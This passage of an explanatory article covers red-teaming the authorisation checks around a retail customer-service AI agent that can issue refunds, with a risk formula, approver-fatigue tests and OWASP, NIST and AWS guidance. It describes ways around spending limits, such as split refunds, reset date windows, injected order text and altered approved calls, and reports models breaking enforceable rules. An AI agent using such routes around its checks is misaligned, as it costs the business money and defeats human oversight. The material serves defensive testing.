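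The regression suite missed it because the test checked only the payment ledger. The forbidden outcome was any order costing the retailer more than 500 dollars, in any form, without approval. The retailer rewrites the rule and the test to check the total of refunds and credit, and the testers look for a third way around the limit, such as sending a free replacement.

This work should have started a month earlier, when the new tool was connected. It should also start whenever the agent gets a new model, even if no rule changes. The testers rerun the attacks with the check off, because the attacks may succeed more or less often against the new model. They also rerun ordinary tasks with the check on, because the new model may fill in arguments differently. For example, if it starts writing amounts in cents, it will enter the 60-dollar kettle refund as 6,000 and the gateway will refuse it.

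### Testing the check itself

With a check in place, the testers have four more things to attack.

**Coverage.** The testers need a list of everything the agent's credentials can reach. In May 2026, the US agencies CISA and NSA and their partners advised organisations to know what an agent can reach before granting it access, and to check again as its connections change, according to Kovalsky in *The First Federal Guidance on AI Agents Is Here*. Kovalsky works for a security vendor, but the advice is easy to justify because access tends to grow as developers connect new tools. From the agent's machine, the testers can use every credential they find there to attempt a one-dollar refund that bypasses the gateway. Every attempt should fail. The testers should also take the decision service offline and confirm that refunds stop.

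The retailer can continue this test after release by comparing the payment ledger with the decision log each night. Every refund in the ledger should match an "allow" in the log, and any refund without a match bypassed the check.

The quickest way to attack the authorisation rules is for a tester who has read them to write tool calls by hand, without using the model, and try to extract as much money as possible. This sets the first factor to 100% and shows what the rules would permit if an attacker controlled the model completely. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends boundary tests in which testers also try to exceed limits on authority, data, resources and time, both directly and indirectly.

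Some rules rely on facts from the retailer's own databases, so the testers should ask who can write each one. Stevens (2026), in *The Ticket That Tells the Agent What to Do*, points out that a free-text column in an orders table is customer input, even when it arrives through a query the company wrote. Dates and owners can be unreliable too. If the database updates an order's date whenever the customer edits the delivery address, a customer can restart the 90-day period at any time.

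**Human approvers.** If the rules refer some calls to a supervisor, the formula needs another term:

*P(harm) = P(proposed) × [P(permitted) + P(referred) × P(approved)]*

Suppose the model proposes a harmful call in 20% of attempts, and the rules permit 5% of these calls outright and refer another 10% to the supervisor, who approves half of them. A harmful call then runs in 20% × (5% + 5%), or 2%, of attempts. Careless approval doubles the risk, which would be 1% if the supervisor rejected every harmful call referred to her.

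NIST calls the underlying problem consent fatigue and compares it to attacks in which thieves send someone so many login requests that the person eventually approves one. The retailer could tell supervisors that it mixes a few harmless fake requests in with the real ones, then measure how many of the fakes they approve at busy and quiet times. If supervisors approve most of the fakes, sending them fewer requests may help more than adding another on-screen warning.

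The testers should also try to change a call after approval. In Stevens's design, one hash ties each approval to the employee, the task, the support ticket and the exact arguments, so changing a recipient should invalidate the approval. Replies without customer data can go out once an employee approves them, but even with the hash, replies with account data remain drafts that the employee has to send.

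### Relying mainly on testing and training

A company could reasonably put most of its effort into the model. Somebody has to foresee a harm to write a rule against it, but a well-trained model may decline a harmful request that nobody foresaw. Training can also improve what the agent writes to customers and how it handles doubtful damage claims, and rules on tool calls do little about either. Models have also improved, and in Hong and colleagues' airline test, GPT-5 broke enforceable rules less than half as often as GPT-4o. Some runtime rules, especially broad ones on untrusted data, also block a lot of legitimate work.

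This may be enough for an agent that answers questions and can refund at most 20 dollars. It isn't enough for larger payments, because an attacker can keep trying and tests can't show that the failure rate is low enough. Test results also stop applying when the model is replaced. As Uchibeke notes, a company that relies on training to enforce a policy has to retrain and redeploy the model when the policy changes, whereas changing a limit written as a rule takes one edit. A 500-dollar limit is easy to write and blocks almost no legitimate work, so there is little reason to rely on the model's judgement instead.

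### Relying mainly on enforcement

The formula can also be used to argue the opposite. If the second factor is zero, the company doesn't need to know how easily people can persuade its model, and a new model can't make matters worse. A solver can prove that a limit holds for every possible request, which testing can't do for a model. Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control* (2026) covers guidance whose authors include Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation. They write that "the model is never the control" and call default deny for tool calls the most critical design pattern in agent security. A company could go further and give the agent so few permissions that it can't do anything worth worrying about.

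That works for some agents, but the retailer wants its agent to refund broken kettles without a supervisor, and such an agent can also refund kettles that aren't broken. When a customer falsely claims damage, the model's judgement is often the only safeguard available. Also, the second factor is zero only for harms that the rules describe. The split sofa refund, for example, satisfied every rule the retailer had until testers found it.

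Uchibeke, whose company sells enforcement, treats it as one of four layers: model training, authorisation of each call, isolation of the running agent to contain damage, and evaluation of completed runs, with the results feeding back into training and policy. Uchibeke claims that removing any one leaves a gap. The retailer could still spend more on some layers than others. Where it can define an unacceptable action exactly, it should write the rule first, then use tests to try to break it. Where the harm depends on what is true or what a customer meant, it should test the model more and keep the limits low.

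### What OWASP, NIST and AWS ask for

OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes widely used lists of software security risks, now has a top ten for agents. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* gives the first three as hijacking of the agent's goal, misuse of tools, and abuse of identity and privilege. The remedies in TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* include strict input validation, human oversight and "least agency", which means giving an agent only as much autonomy as its task needs. TechRepublic advises companies to use the list for threat modelling before they deploy an agent, which would give testers their first set of forbidden outcomes. According to Uchibeke's own comparison, the Open Agent Passport fully covers one of the ten risks, partly covers seven and doesn't cover the two that concern the agent's output and poisoned knowledge.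 A company needs other measures for those two.

NIST's work is less finished. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026 to support industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agent security. According to Mondaq's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative*, the initiative is likely to produce voluntary guidelines that may become standard practice. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), published the same month, is a draft plan for a project on the subject. It drew more than 600 responses.

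Ten design tenets followed in October. Under these tenets, as summarised in Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, companies should keep what an agent may do separate from what it decides to try, and record its actions in a log it can't alter. They should also keep access minimal and temporary, and involve humans when the stakes are higher. NIST says that "guardrails alone are insufficient", but accepts that current standards and technology don't fully meet every tenet. A practice guide with worked implementations is still to come.

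AWS's guidance is the most concrete of the three, partly because it describes AWS's own products. AWS recommends a default-deny check outside the model, a log-only trial before enforcement, and human review of calls that change data, send email or move money, with requests passed to someone else if the reviewer doesn't answer in time. It also recommends limiting how fast agents can make calls and removing unused permissions every quarter. None of the nine steps involves attacking the finished gateway. A retailer that followed them would learn from the log-only trial whether its rules block honest customers, but would still need testers to find out whether the rules stop attackers.
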